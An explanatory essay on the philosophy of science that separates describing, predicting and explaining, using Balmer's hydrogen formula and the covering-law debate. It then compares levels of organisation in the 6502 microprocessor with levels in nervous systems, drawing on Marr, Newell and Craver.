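# Explanation, description and prediction in the study of microprocessors and brains

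## What is the difference between describing, predicting and explaining?

Describing a system means stating what it does. Predicting means stating something about it that one does not yet know, usually what it will do next. Explaining means saying why it behaves as it does, which in many sciences means showing how its parts produce the behaviour. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about how the three relate, because a scientist can succeed at one and fail at another, and any of them can be mistaken for understanding.

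A microprocessor is the chip in a computer that carries out a program's instructions. It is useful to compare with a brain because people designed it and know how it works. When a method yields a good description of a chip, or a model that predicts its outputs, researchers can compare the result with how the chip is known to work and see what is missing. They can't check results about the brain this way, because nobody knows how a brain works.

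Microprocessors and brains both consist of very many small units that pass electrical signals to each other. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers connect transistors so that some control others, and a handful can compute a simple logical function, such as giving a high voltage only when two inputs are both high. A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When their combined effect drives its voltage past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre. At the fibre's endings, the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next cells more or less likely to send spikes.

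A *phenomenon* is the behaviour or capacity that somebody wants to describe, predict or explain, such as a chip's ability to add two numbers or a person's ability to recognise a face. A *mechanism* consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. A *model* is a stand-in for the system, and may be an equation, a program, a diagram or a physical device. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver requires only that, to count as a model, something turn inputs into outputs in a way reasonably similar to the way the real system does, whatever happens in between. He mentions a machine made from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays competent noughts and crosses, but a blueprint of its gears would not explain how people play the game.

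A description can be true, detailed and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which accurately describes what a species looks like but doesn't explain why it came to look that way.

### Balmer's formula

One case from physics shows all three achievements in turn. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as bright lines when a prism spreads the light out. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of these lines with great care. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, looked for a rule that would give all four. He found that they equal 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look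 haphazard until one rewrites the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32. Then the numerators run 3², 4², 5², 6², and every denominator is smaller than its numerator by four:

wavelength = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

| n | Formula (ångströms) | Measured (ångströms) | Did Balmer build the formula from this line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 (Ångström) | Yes |
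| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 (Vogel) | No |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887.5 (Huggins) | No |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 (Huggins) | No |
| 10 | 3797.53 | 3795 (Huggins) | No |
| 11 | 3770.24 | 3767.5 (Huggins) | No |

For n = 3 to 6 the formula is a description. It fits four wavelengths with one expression, each to within about one part in 40,000. For n = 7 it gave a line that Balmer "knew nothing of", and he suspected that the formula might fail there. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, then told him that other observers had already measured this line and several more, and that they lay close to where the formula put them. Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), defines prediction by what the predictor knows, so the n = 7 line counts as a prediction because Balmer did not know it had been measured. Balmer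 also calculated lines for higher values of n, up to 17, whose wavelengths he did not know, and left the pattern to be tested by observation.

None of this explained why hydrogen has these lines. Balmer found the rule by trying out numbers, and neither the 4 nor the 3645.6 stood for anything in a hydrogen atom. Physicists looked for a reason but did not find one until Niels Bohr's work of 1913 (*Spectroscopy* magazine), 15 years after Balmer's death (Linda Hall Library).

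Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that state n has the energy −E/n², where E is a fixed amount. When the electron drops from state n to state 2, the atom gives off the energy E × (1/4 − 1/n²) as light. The light's wavelength is Planck's constant times the speed of light, divided by this energy. That equals a constant times n²/(n² − 4), which is Balmer's formula. The 4 is the square of 2, the number of the state in which the electron lands. Bohr could also calculate the formula's constant from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, whereas Balmer had to fit it to the data.

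The difference shows when one goes beyond the original lines. Balmer guessed that other whole squares might replace the 4 in his formula. If 4² replaces 2² and the constant in front stays at 3645.6, the first line (n = 5) should lie near 10,100 ångströms. In Bohr's model, changing the state the electron lands in also changes the constant, and the line should lie near 40,500. Frederick Brackett discovered the series in the infrared in 1922, and Bohr's figure is correct. Balmer's formula fitted his lines superbly, but he had no way to tell which parts of it would have to change for other series.

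### The covering-law account

What does Bohr's model have that Balmer's formula lacks? The account of explanation that dominated the mid-twentieth century has trouble giving an answer. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that science seeks to answer "why?" as well as "what?", and that the answer to a "why?" takes the form of an argument. Its premises are of two kinds, statements of particular conditions and statements of general laws. Its conclusion is a sentence that describes the phenomenon:

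conditions C₁, C₂, …, together with laws L₁, L₂, …, entail E, the description of the phenomenon.

Their opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then climbs quickly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws cover how much glass and mercury expand with heat and how poorly glass conducts it. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass, and the column rises. Anyone who knew these conditions and laws could have worked out the drop and the rise.

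Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law that the derivation needs. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment. Finally, the premises must be true, not just well supported by the evidence of the day. If later findings refute a premise, the argument was never an explanation. This last condition is a problem for Bohr's model of the atom, because quantum mechanics replaced its fixed electron orbits in the 1920s but kept its energy levels. On a strict reading, the orbits never explained anything, and any explanatory force the model had came from the energy levels.

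The account also depends on telling laws apart from generalisations that merely happen to be true. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Wesley Salmon compares the statement that no sphere of enriched uranium has a mass above 100,000 kilograms with the same statement about gold. No such uranium sphere could exist, because a few kilograms are enough to start a runaway chain reaction. The gold statement may also be true, but nothing in physics rules out making such a sphere. Only the uranium statement looks like a law, yet both pass the tests for lawlikeness that Hempel and Oppenheim proposed. Philosophers still have not agreed on a criterion for separating laws from accidental generalisations.

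If an explanation is an argument of this kind, prediction is nearly the same thing. A scientist who knows the conditions and the laws before the event can use the argument to predict it, and one who assembles the argument afterwards can use it to explain the event. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this difference merely pragmatic. They held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had its premises been known in time. Philosophers came to call this view the *symmetry thesis*. By its standard, "The tyre burst" is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

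### Barometers and flagpoles

The thesis claims that every explanation could have been a prediction and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Salmon points out in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that the first claim is hard to fault if one considers only deductive arguments. It amounts to saying that the conclusion follows from the premises.

In statistical cases, a factor can explain an event without making it likely enough to predict. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people who went through the earlier stages untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. The sensible prediction for any one untreated patient is that paresis will not develop, but if it does, the untreated syphilis explains it.

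The claim that predictions could serve as explanations fared much worse. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a reliable sign of a storm. If a storm always followed, then "the reading fell sharply" and "whenever the reading falls sharply, a storm follows" would entail that there will be a storm, which satisfies the schema. But the reading does not explain the storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure produces both, and breaking the barometer would not prevent the storm. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but did not know what connected the two.

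The flagpole example, due to Sylvain Bromberger, shows that the trouble goes beyond missing causes. A pole of height h stands on flat ground, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length h / tan θ, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. With the same law and the same logic, a surveyor can deduce the pole's height by multiplying the length of the shadow by tan θ. But this second derivation doesn't explain why the pole is that tall, because its height depends on whoever put it up and not on its shadow.

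Salmon argues that explanation runs from causes to effects, while deduction can run either way. For example, the pole causes the shadow, but not vice versa. Defenders of the covering-law account wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws and regularities, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an appeal to causes would not satisfy them without an account of what causes are. In 1965 Hempel doubted that common sense could settle such cases. A pendulum's period depends on its length, and people readily say that the length explains the period because one can alter the length to control the period. Hempel observed that one can also alter the period, by altering the length. One can reply that this concedes the point, since one cannot alter the period first and have the length change as a result. But Hempel was right that the intuition needed to be turned into a theory.

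Most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Hempel himself left open whether every prediction is also an explanation. Balmer's formula, like the barometer, predicts without explaining. The formula and the statement "this is the hydrogen line with n = 3" together imply a wavelength of about 6562 ångströms. If the formula counts as a law, this derivation meets all four conditions for an explanation, which is a good reason to think that they are not enough.

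### Prediction as a test

Douglas thinks that philosophers then overreacted. Once they found that prediction and explanation are different, they stopped discussing the two together. She points to a paragraph in the 1948 paper which says that explanation owes its importance to its "potential predictive force". Hempel dropped that paragraph when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

Douglas's own proposal is looser than the symmetry thesis. An explanation should help people work out further consequences they can test, but it need not have been able to predict the event it explains. The test results either support the explanation or help people find where it is wrong. When Uranus departed from the path calculated from Newton's laws, astronomers used the explanation of its motion to work out what to reconsider, and they found another planet, Neptune. Mercury's departure from its calculated path instead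 required a change to the law itself. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots describes causes, but Douglas does not count it as a scientific explanation because it has no such testable consequences, or only ones that fail at once. Paresis is not a problem for this view, because an explanation of the disease need not predict which patients will fall ill, as long as it has other consequences that doctors can test.

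Douglas's test gives a reason to care about prediction without equating it with explanation. But it does not distinguish explanations from other things that predict well, since Balmer's formula also made new, successful predictions. The test is better at exposing bad explanations than at identifying what a summary lacks.

### What, how and why

Neuroscientists have their own classification of models, which comes from *Theoretical Neuroscience*, a textbook by Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott. *Descriptive* models describe what neurons and circuits do. They "summarize data compactly", as Jessica Thompson quotes the book in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, without addressing how the anatomy and physiology produce those data. *Mechanistic* models show how they do. *Interpretive* models address why a nervous system works this way, meaning what the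 arrangement achieves, such as how efficiently it carries information.

Some cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. A curve that gives a cell's firing rate at each angle is a descriptive model. In a mechanistic model, the cell might receive signals from earlier cells, each of which responds to one small spot in the visual field. These spots would lie in a row, so that an edge along the row excites all the earlier cells together. An interpretive model might show that natural scenes are full of edges, and that these cells can represent such scenes with only a few of them active at once.

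The same questions apply to the circuit in a chip that adds numbers. A table of its outputs for every pair of inputs describes what it does. A diagram of its transistors, with the path by which a carry passes from one column to the next, shows how it does this. Arithmetic explains why there is a carry at all, since when numbers are written in columns, the excess from a sum too large for one column has to be added to the next.

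The word "why" has changed its meaning. For Hempel and Oppenheim, answering a "why" question means giving the conditions and laws that brought something about, which a good mechanistic model would do. In the neuroscientists' scheme, it means explaining what something is good for. An interpretive model can correctly identify the benefit of a cell's response without describing the wiring behind it.

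Thompson does not think less of descriptive work, since nobody can explain a phenomenon before knowing that it exists. But she worries about calling such work explanation, because researchers who believe they are already explaining will not spend time finding out how to explain.

### Models that explain and people who understand

So far the question has been what makes a model or an argument an explanation, which concerns how the model relates to the system. Craver's criteria for explanatory models are one answer. What makes a person understand the system is a different question, about what the person can grasp or do with the model.

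Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions do not mention people. Critics such as Michael Scriven objected that explanations are things people ask for and give, and Salmon grants that an explanation that satisfies one person may be unsuitable for another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a view from cognitive science on which an explanation is a kind of mental representation, so nothing counts as an explanation until it is in someone's head.

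It is useful to distinguish explanation from the sense of understanding, because either can occur without the other. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the sense of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight alone. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on a story that they would never have come up with beforehand. A model can also contain everything an explanation requires without helping anyone understand. Craver says that a description of every relevant part and activity in a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", who cannot remember so many details or follow so many interactions at once. An engineer could have a complete and correct list of a chip's transistors and the connections between them, and still have no idea how the chip adds two numbers.

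## How do levels in a microprocessor compare with levels in a nervous system?

A list of transistors and connections doesn't show which of them belong together. Textbooks show this by describing the chip in stages, each of which combines parts from the one before. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treat such an account as a satisfying understanding of a processor and judge the methods of neuroscience by how close they come to it. They study the MOS 6502, which has 3,510 transistors that work as switches. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System.

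### From a transistor to a program

The chip's designers let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A *logic gate* is a small circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. To make one, designers can place two transistors in a row between an output wire and ground, which stays at the low voltage. Another component weakly pulls the output towards the high voltage. If both inputs are high, both transistors conduct and the output goes low. Otherwise, the path to ground is broken and the output stays high. This is a NAND gate (short for "not and"), because it gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers can build every other logical function out of NAND gates. For example, four of them make an XOR gate ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

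A *one-bit adder* combines gates to add one column of a binary sum. Its inputs are a digit from each number, A and B, and the carry from the column to the right:

sum = A xor B xor carry-in

carry-out = (A and B) or (carry-in and (A xor B))

The sum is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. The carry-out is 1 when at least two of them are, which happens if A and B are both 1, or if only one of them is and a carry comes in as well. In binary, 3 is 011 and 1 is 001, and adding them takes three columns:

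| Column | A | B | Carry-in | A xor B | Sum | Carry-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom row up, the sums are 1, 0 and 0, and 100 is binary for 4.

The 6502 adds eight columns in this way, so it can work with numbers up to 255. The adders belong to the *arithmetic logic unit* (ALU), which also has circuits for operations such as "and" and "or". *Registers* are circuits that each hold one byte, or eight binary digits, until something overwrites it. The *decoder* turns an instruction into signals that connect the registers to the ALU or disconnect them. The chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out.

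A *program* is a list of such instructions. To add 1 to 3, a program for the 6502 loads 3 into the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. It then sets the carry to 0, adds 1, and copies the accumulator to memory. Each instruction is a number. For example, 105 stands for "add the next byte to the accumulator", so the addition step consists of the bytes 105 and 1.

### What each stage adds

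Transistors explain why the output of a NAND gate drops when both inputs are high, but the transistors alone don't make it a NAND gate. If the designers had let the low voltage stand for 1, the same circuit would give 1 only when both inputs are 0, which is a different logical function. Similarly, an xor gate on its own doesn't show that it is part of an addition. To understand why eight adders give 0 for 255 + 1, one has to follow the carry from column to column and see that the eighth column's carry has no ninth column to go to.

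The adders alone do not show that the chip can subtract, because subtraction uses the same adders with different signals from the decoder. To calculate 3 − 1, the ALU reverses every digit of 1, so that 001 becomes 110, and feeds a carry of 1 into the first column. Then 011 + 110 + 1 gives 1010, and the last three digits are binary for 2. Registers give the chip a memory, so its response to an input can depend on what happened earlier. No circuit explains why the chip is adding 3 and 1 rather than 5 and 7, because that depends on the program.

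The program also affects what a pattern of voltages stands for. The pattern for 105 is an instruction if the chip fetches it as one, a number if the chip adds it to something, and the letter "i" if a program prints it as text. *Marr's Three Levels* gives a mechanical example of the same thing. In a carburettor, a valve that controls airflow is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them.

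The higher levels have no forces of their own. Somebody who knew every connection and the contents of memory could in principle calculate every voltage from moment to moment. Much of the calculation would track differences that do not affect the processor's output, such as whether a "high" wire is at 4.8 volts or 4.6, and it would not reveal which differences matter.

### Newell's levels of a computer

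The computer scientist Allen Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, gave such stages an exact definition. A level has a *medium*, which is whatever the system processes, and *components* that process it. It has *laws of composition* for connecting components into a system, and *laws of behaviour* by which the system's behaviour follows from its components and their connections. Newell's levels run from physical devices through electrical circuits, logic circuits and register transfer (the movement of bytes between registers and units such as the ALU) to programs. He compares two of them like this:

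| | Register transfer | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Rows of binary digits | Symbols and expressions |
| Components | Registers, functional units | Memories, operations |
| Composition | Paths along which data can move | Symbols that designate or are associated with others |
| Behaviour | Logical operations | Carrying out instructions in sequence |

One can define each level without mentioning any other, so programmers can work without knowing about logic circuits. One can also define everything at a level in terms of the level below. For example, a designer can specify a register as an arrangement of gates. Newell considers neither definition more fundamental, but insists that both must exist and agree.

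Newell also argues that levels are facts about the physical world, not just ways of leaving out detail. Any object can be described by its mass alone, but most arrangements of transistors are not logic circuits, because their voltages do not settle at two clearly separate values. The systems at each level are a special class of the systems at the level below, and engineers work hard to make chips that belong to that class. If Newell is right, one cannot assume that a brain has such levels, since no engineer made sure that it would.

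Even in computers the levels are approximate, and events at a lower level can produce behaviour that can't be explained at a higher one. For example, the 6502's documentation defines only 151 of the 256 possible instruction bytes, but programmers found that many of the others also do something. Some load the same byte into two registers at once, because their bits happen to activate the decoder circuits for two different load instructions.

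Newell's main aim was to propose a level above programs. Its medium is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People rely on this law when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come, and they don't need to know how her brain stores the address. Newell granted that this level is odd, since it has no laws for composing an agent out of components, and presented its existence as a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

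### Marr's levels of analysis

David Marr, who studied vision, used "level" differently, to mean a kind of question about a system. He explains his three levels using the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*.

The *computational* level concerns what the machine computes and why. It computes sums because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods should not affect the total. A customer who splits the goods into two piles and pays for each separately should pay the same in total, and one who returns an item should get its price back.

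Marr's four rules (zero, order, grouping and inverses) do not quite define addition as pure algebra, although he calls it a theorem that they do. A cash register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, but it would charge about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item together. This register is ruled out because a customer who pays for the two items separately pays £7, and a single bill has to match that. So one cannot find out why the machine adds without looking at how people pay for things.

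The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how a cash register adds. It might use decimal numerals, add the units first and carry whenever a column exceeds 9. Roman numerals would require a different procedure. The level of *hardware implementation* concerns what physically carries out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. A child who adds on paper may be using the same algorithm as the cash register. Conversely, two chips with the same kind of transistor can use different algorithms. One passes the carry from column to column, and the other saves time by calculating several carries at once from the original digits.

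Marr thought that the three levels constrain each other only loosely, and that some phenomena need explaining at just one or two of them. Afterimages, such as the spot that people see after staring at a light bulb, are explained mostly by the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it, needs explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied by an account that didn't mention that the drawing also fits two different solid cubes.

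Marr gave priority to the computational level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. He did not always use three levels, though. His working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four, because he treated the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms separately from the hardware.

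Craver writes in *Levels* that Marr's hardware, algorithm and computation are different ways of describing the same thing as a whole. The levels do not differ in size, since one can ask all three of Marr's questions about a one-bit adder, the ALU or the whole chip. An algorithm is also not a part of the chip: one can point to the adders under a microscope, but not to a separate part that is the carrying procedure.

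Craver adds that one of these descriptions can change while another stays the same. For example, a procedure for subtraction performs division if its inputs are logarithms. The procedure that calculates 3 − 1 = 2 also calculates 8 ÷ 2 = 4 if each number is read as an exponent of 2, since 2³ = 8, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4.

### Craver's levels of mechanism

Craver's levels consist of parts and wholes. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver place a part's activity at a lower level than a whole's activity if and only if the part and its activity are components of what the whole does. A part is a component only if it contributes to what the whole does. A maker's mark on the surface of a chip is part of the chip, but it is not a component of the chip's adding.

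The parts also have to be organised. Grinding a chip to powder doesn't change its mass, which is the sum of the masses of its parts, but it destroys the chip's ability to add. Many explanations in neuroscience describe organised wholes whose parts are themselves organised wholes. For example, Craver mentions an explanation of how animals remember places that runs from memory systems to the organisation of certain cells, to changes in the strength of synapses (the junctions between neurons), to the flow of ions through a cell's membrane.

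These levels apply only within a single mechanism. Povich and Craver say that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi, brain structures involved in memory, are at a higher or lower level than horses. The same is true of a transistor in the adder and a register elsewhere on the chip. Calling them "at the same level" means only that neither is a component of the other. There may also be no correct number of levels in a mechanism. Craver (2015) says in *Mechanisms and Emergence* that where researchers decide to locate a level depends partly on their techniques and on how they characterise the phenomenon.

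This conflicts with the 1958 proposal by the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam that the whole world has six layers, from elementary particles to societies, each with its own science. It also conflicts with some common uses of the word "higher". Neuroscientists call some visual areas "higher" than others because signals reach them later, but the earlier areas are not parts of the later ones. Similarly, the chip's decoder controls the ALU but does not contain it.

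| | What the levels are | How one level relates to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell | Kinds of system, each with its own medium and laws | Engineers can build systems of the higher kind from systems of the lower | Programs, register transfer, logic circuits |
| Marr | Questions about one system | An algorithm carries out a computation, and hardware carries out the algorithm | Adding, carrying from right to left, switching transistors |
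| Craver | Activities of a whole and of its components | The lower activity helps make up the higher | The ALU adds, one adder produces a carry, one transistor switches |

### Do neurons correspond to transistors?

Jonas and Kording liken the levels of a chip, from transistor to gate, one-bit adder and ALU, to the levels of a brain, from synapse to neuron, microcircuit (a small group of connected neurons) and region. They point out that chips and brains both have specialised modules and memory, and that both can route information flexibly.

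The levels in a nervous system don't quite form a series of parts and wholes, even at the bottom. A transistor is part of a gate, but a synapse is not part of a neuron, since, as Craver notes, it consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another, and the gap between them.

Neurons are only partly comparable to the transistors and logic gates of a microprocessor. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that idealised neurons can act as logic gates. For example, a cell that fires only when two inputs are active together computes "and". Real neurons do more than this. Conventional computers have roughly as many connections as gates, whereas the brain, by Marr's estimate, has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells. He thought this was because nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions, while the wires on a chip have to lie more or less flat. The simulated 6502 has one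 type of transistor, which always responds in the same way, but the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and their responses are partly random.

A single branch of a neuron can compute a function that takes several logic gates. Some branches in the human cortex produce electrical pulses that are strongest at a moderate input and weaker at a larger one. Such a branch could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which is the XOR function and takes four NAND gates. The ion channel, a protein pore in the cell's membrane, might be a better physical match for the transistor. In many channels, the voltage across the membrane controls whether current can flow, much as the voltage at one terminal does in a transistor. But a single channel opens and closes at random, and a neuron depends on the combined effect of thousands of them.

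The chip's levels do not match the brain's one to one, and Jonas and Kording do not claim that they do. They say that in scale and specialisation the 6502 is closer to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, than to a mouse. A loose similarity is enough for their purposes because most of the differences make the chip easier to analyse, so if a method fails on the chip, its users can't blame the complexity of neurons.

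### Interfaces and programs

Engineers design chips to keep the levels separate. Each gate's output goes fully high or fully low even if its inputs are slightly off, so small errors do not build up from one gate to the next, and someone designing an adder can ignore voltages.

Spikes resemble a microprocessor's digital signals to some extent. A nerve fibre generally carries a full spike or none, however far the cell's voltage went past the threshold. But many cells in the retina, and most neurons in *C. elegans*, usually signal with voltages that vary smoothly. At a synapse, a spike does not always cause the release of chemicals. Pillow (2024) cites this kind of leakage between levels to argue that levels in biological systems are not separate in the way Marr's scheme requires.

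There is also evidence that some low-level details of a nervous system have little effect on what it does at higher levels. In crabs, certain neurons drive the stomach's rhythmic movements. The number of ion channels of a given type in these neurons can differ two- to fourfold between animals, yet the rhythm is much the same. Someone explaining the rhythm can therefore treat many combinations of channels as equivalent. But researchers have to discover such equivalences one at a time, whereas a chip's designers decide on them in advance and write them down.

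Program and hardware are harder to separate in a brain than in a microprocessor. The 6502 can run Donkey Kong and then Space Invaders without any change to the connections between its transistors. When an animal learns, the strengths of its synapses change, so what it has learned is not separate from the machinery that uses it. This makes it difficult to find Newell's program level in the brain, since the law of behaviour at that level is that the system carries out stored instructions one after another.

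The lack of a stored program is less of a problem for Marr's levels. A mechanical cash register has no program, but its gears still follow a procedure for carrying. The eight adders in the 6502 have no program of their own either. One can therefore ask what algorithm a brain circuit uses without assuming that the brain stores it anywhere.

### Modules that people design and modules that evolve

Engineers design chips with separate modules. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the best-known argument for expecting modules in evolved systems too. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of 1,000 parts. When a customer phones, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora first puts together stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of those into a watch, so when he answers the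 phone he loses only the unit he is working on.

Suppose that the chance of a call while either man adds a part is 1 in 100. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units of 10 parts each, but each attempt at a unit succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long per watch. MIT teaching notes on the paper report that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found an error of a factor of two in this calculation. With the correction, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio close to 2,000.

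Simon inferred that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. Evolved systems should therefore be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the parts within a subsystem affect each other much more than they affect parts outside it. Over short periods each subsystem behaves almost independently, and over longer ones it depends only on the overall behaviour of the others. The 6502's registers and ALU fit this description quite well. An adder's operation depends on the bytes it receives, not on the details of the circuits that sent them.

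One objection is that evolution does not put organisms together component by component. Povich and Craver reply that this misses the point, because what matters is that modular systems are more stable. Damaging or changing one module need not disturb the rest. That is a good reason to expect some modules in a brain, but not modules that correspond to tasks people have names for. The MIT notes mention a second use of hierarchy, delegation, which applies to chips but not to brains. A team can divide the work on a chip only if each module has a purpose that its designers can state to each other, but a brain can evolve without its modules having such purposes.

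Modules in a brain may also be hard to recognise. In most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly are close together, so one can find the subsystems by looking at which parts are near each other. Simon observed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, are an exception because they allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Regions of the brain can also take over from damaged ones, which an ALU can't do. Povich and Craver accept that some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. A regular network of simple nodes, for example, may have no level between the behaviour of the whole and the activities of the nodes.

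The brain may still have counterparts to the adder. The most promising candidates are operations that recur in many brain areas, such as dividing a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. But researchers have to establish each one by experiment, and confirming one is little evidence that the rest of the brain can be broken down in the same way.

### Doing without levels

Some researchers want to drop talk of levels altogether. *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) starts from experiments in which scientists alter one molecule in an animal's brain and measure the effect on its behaviour. John Bickle had earlier called the philosophy behind such experiments "ruthless reductionism". On this view, studying circuits and information processing may help researchers find the molecular mechanism, but once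 they have found it, molecules explain behaviour directly. *Laser Lights and Designer Drugs* (2019) argues that such direct links, made "in a single bound", fit experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off better than Craver's account of mechanisms within mechanisms does.

Bickle and colleagues now think that newer tools allow a less one-sided approach, because scientists can alter a molecule and watch cells and circuits as well as behaviour. Their example is an experiment by Shen and colleagues on how mice link memories. Mice explored one cage and later another, and two days afterwards got a mild shock in the second. Mice that had visited the cages five hours apart later froze in both, although they had been shocked only in the second. Those that had visited them seven days apart froze only in the second.

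Two memories formed within hours of each other are thought to become linked because the neurons that store the first stay easily excitable for some hours, so the second tends to use some of the same cells. Recalling one memory then brings back the other. Between 6 and 12 hours after learning, cells in the hippocampus produce much more messenger RNA for CCR5, a receptor best known for its role in HIV infection. CCR5 makes neurons less excitable, which ends the period when memories can link. Old mice have more CCR5 in their neurons and link memories poorly, and deleting the CCR5 gene restored the linking.

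Bickle and colleagues take such results to show that an organism's molecules, cells and circuits all interact within a single system, with no need to rank them. This is a fair objection to the picture of the world in six layers, but it has less force against Craver. The explanation of memory linking refers to a receptor in a cell's membrane, cells in a group, and a group whose reactivation is part of remembering. These are parts and wholes, which is all Craver means by levels. Povich and Craver acknowledge that some philosophers see so modest a notion as giving up on levels, so the disagreement is partly about the word "level".

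Views differ on whether an explanation may skip the steps in between. If disabling one transistor stops Donkey Kong from running, the experimenter has linked the transistor directly to the game but still does not know how the chip runs it. The memory experiment is more informative because it includes the cells and their overlap.

### Does the brain have to be a computer?

Other critics think that Marr's scheme carries over assumptions from engineering. Engineers build computers so that people can use a high-level description and ignore the components. Neuroscientists who look for such a description of a brain are making the convenient assumption that one exists, which could be false.

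Pillow makes a related complaint that starting from the computational level led Marr to algorithms for vision that proved to be dead ends. Meanwhile, people who recorded from brains without such a theory discovered things that no one had predicted by analyzing the task, such as grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places, and replay, in which cells of the hippocampus repeat earlier sequences of activity. Pillow concludes that it may often be easier to understand a biological algorithm by examining the hardware, the opposite of what Marr advised. This is a strong argument about where to begin, but it does not abolish Marr's distinction between levels, since the discovery of grid cells immediately raised the question of what they compute and why.

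In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Chirimuuta describes a dominant view on which computational explanations come close to establishing that the brain is literally a computer. On this view, if a mature model describes a computation and successfully predicts brain data, there are grounds for saying that the brain actually performs that computation. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, Chirimuuta instead interprets such models as analogies, rejecting both the dominant view and the idea that the comparison is only a metaphor. On her interpretation, the brain is like the model in some respects, and which respects count depends partly on scientists' interests and techniques.

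The circuit that holds the eyes still is a good case for comparing the two readings. The brain moves the eyes with a signal for how fast they should turn, but it needs a signal for their position to keep them where they end up. Neurons in the brainstem produce the position signal by integrating the velocity signal, which means adding it up over time. This explains why the circuit's activity stays at a new level after each eye movement. A literal reader would say that the circuit computes an integral. On Chirimuuta's reading, its activity is similar enough to integration for the mathematics to be useful. Neither reading requires the brain to have programs, a decoder or an instruction cycle.

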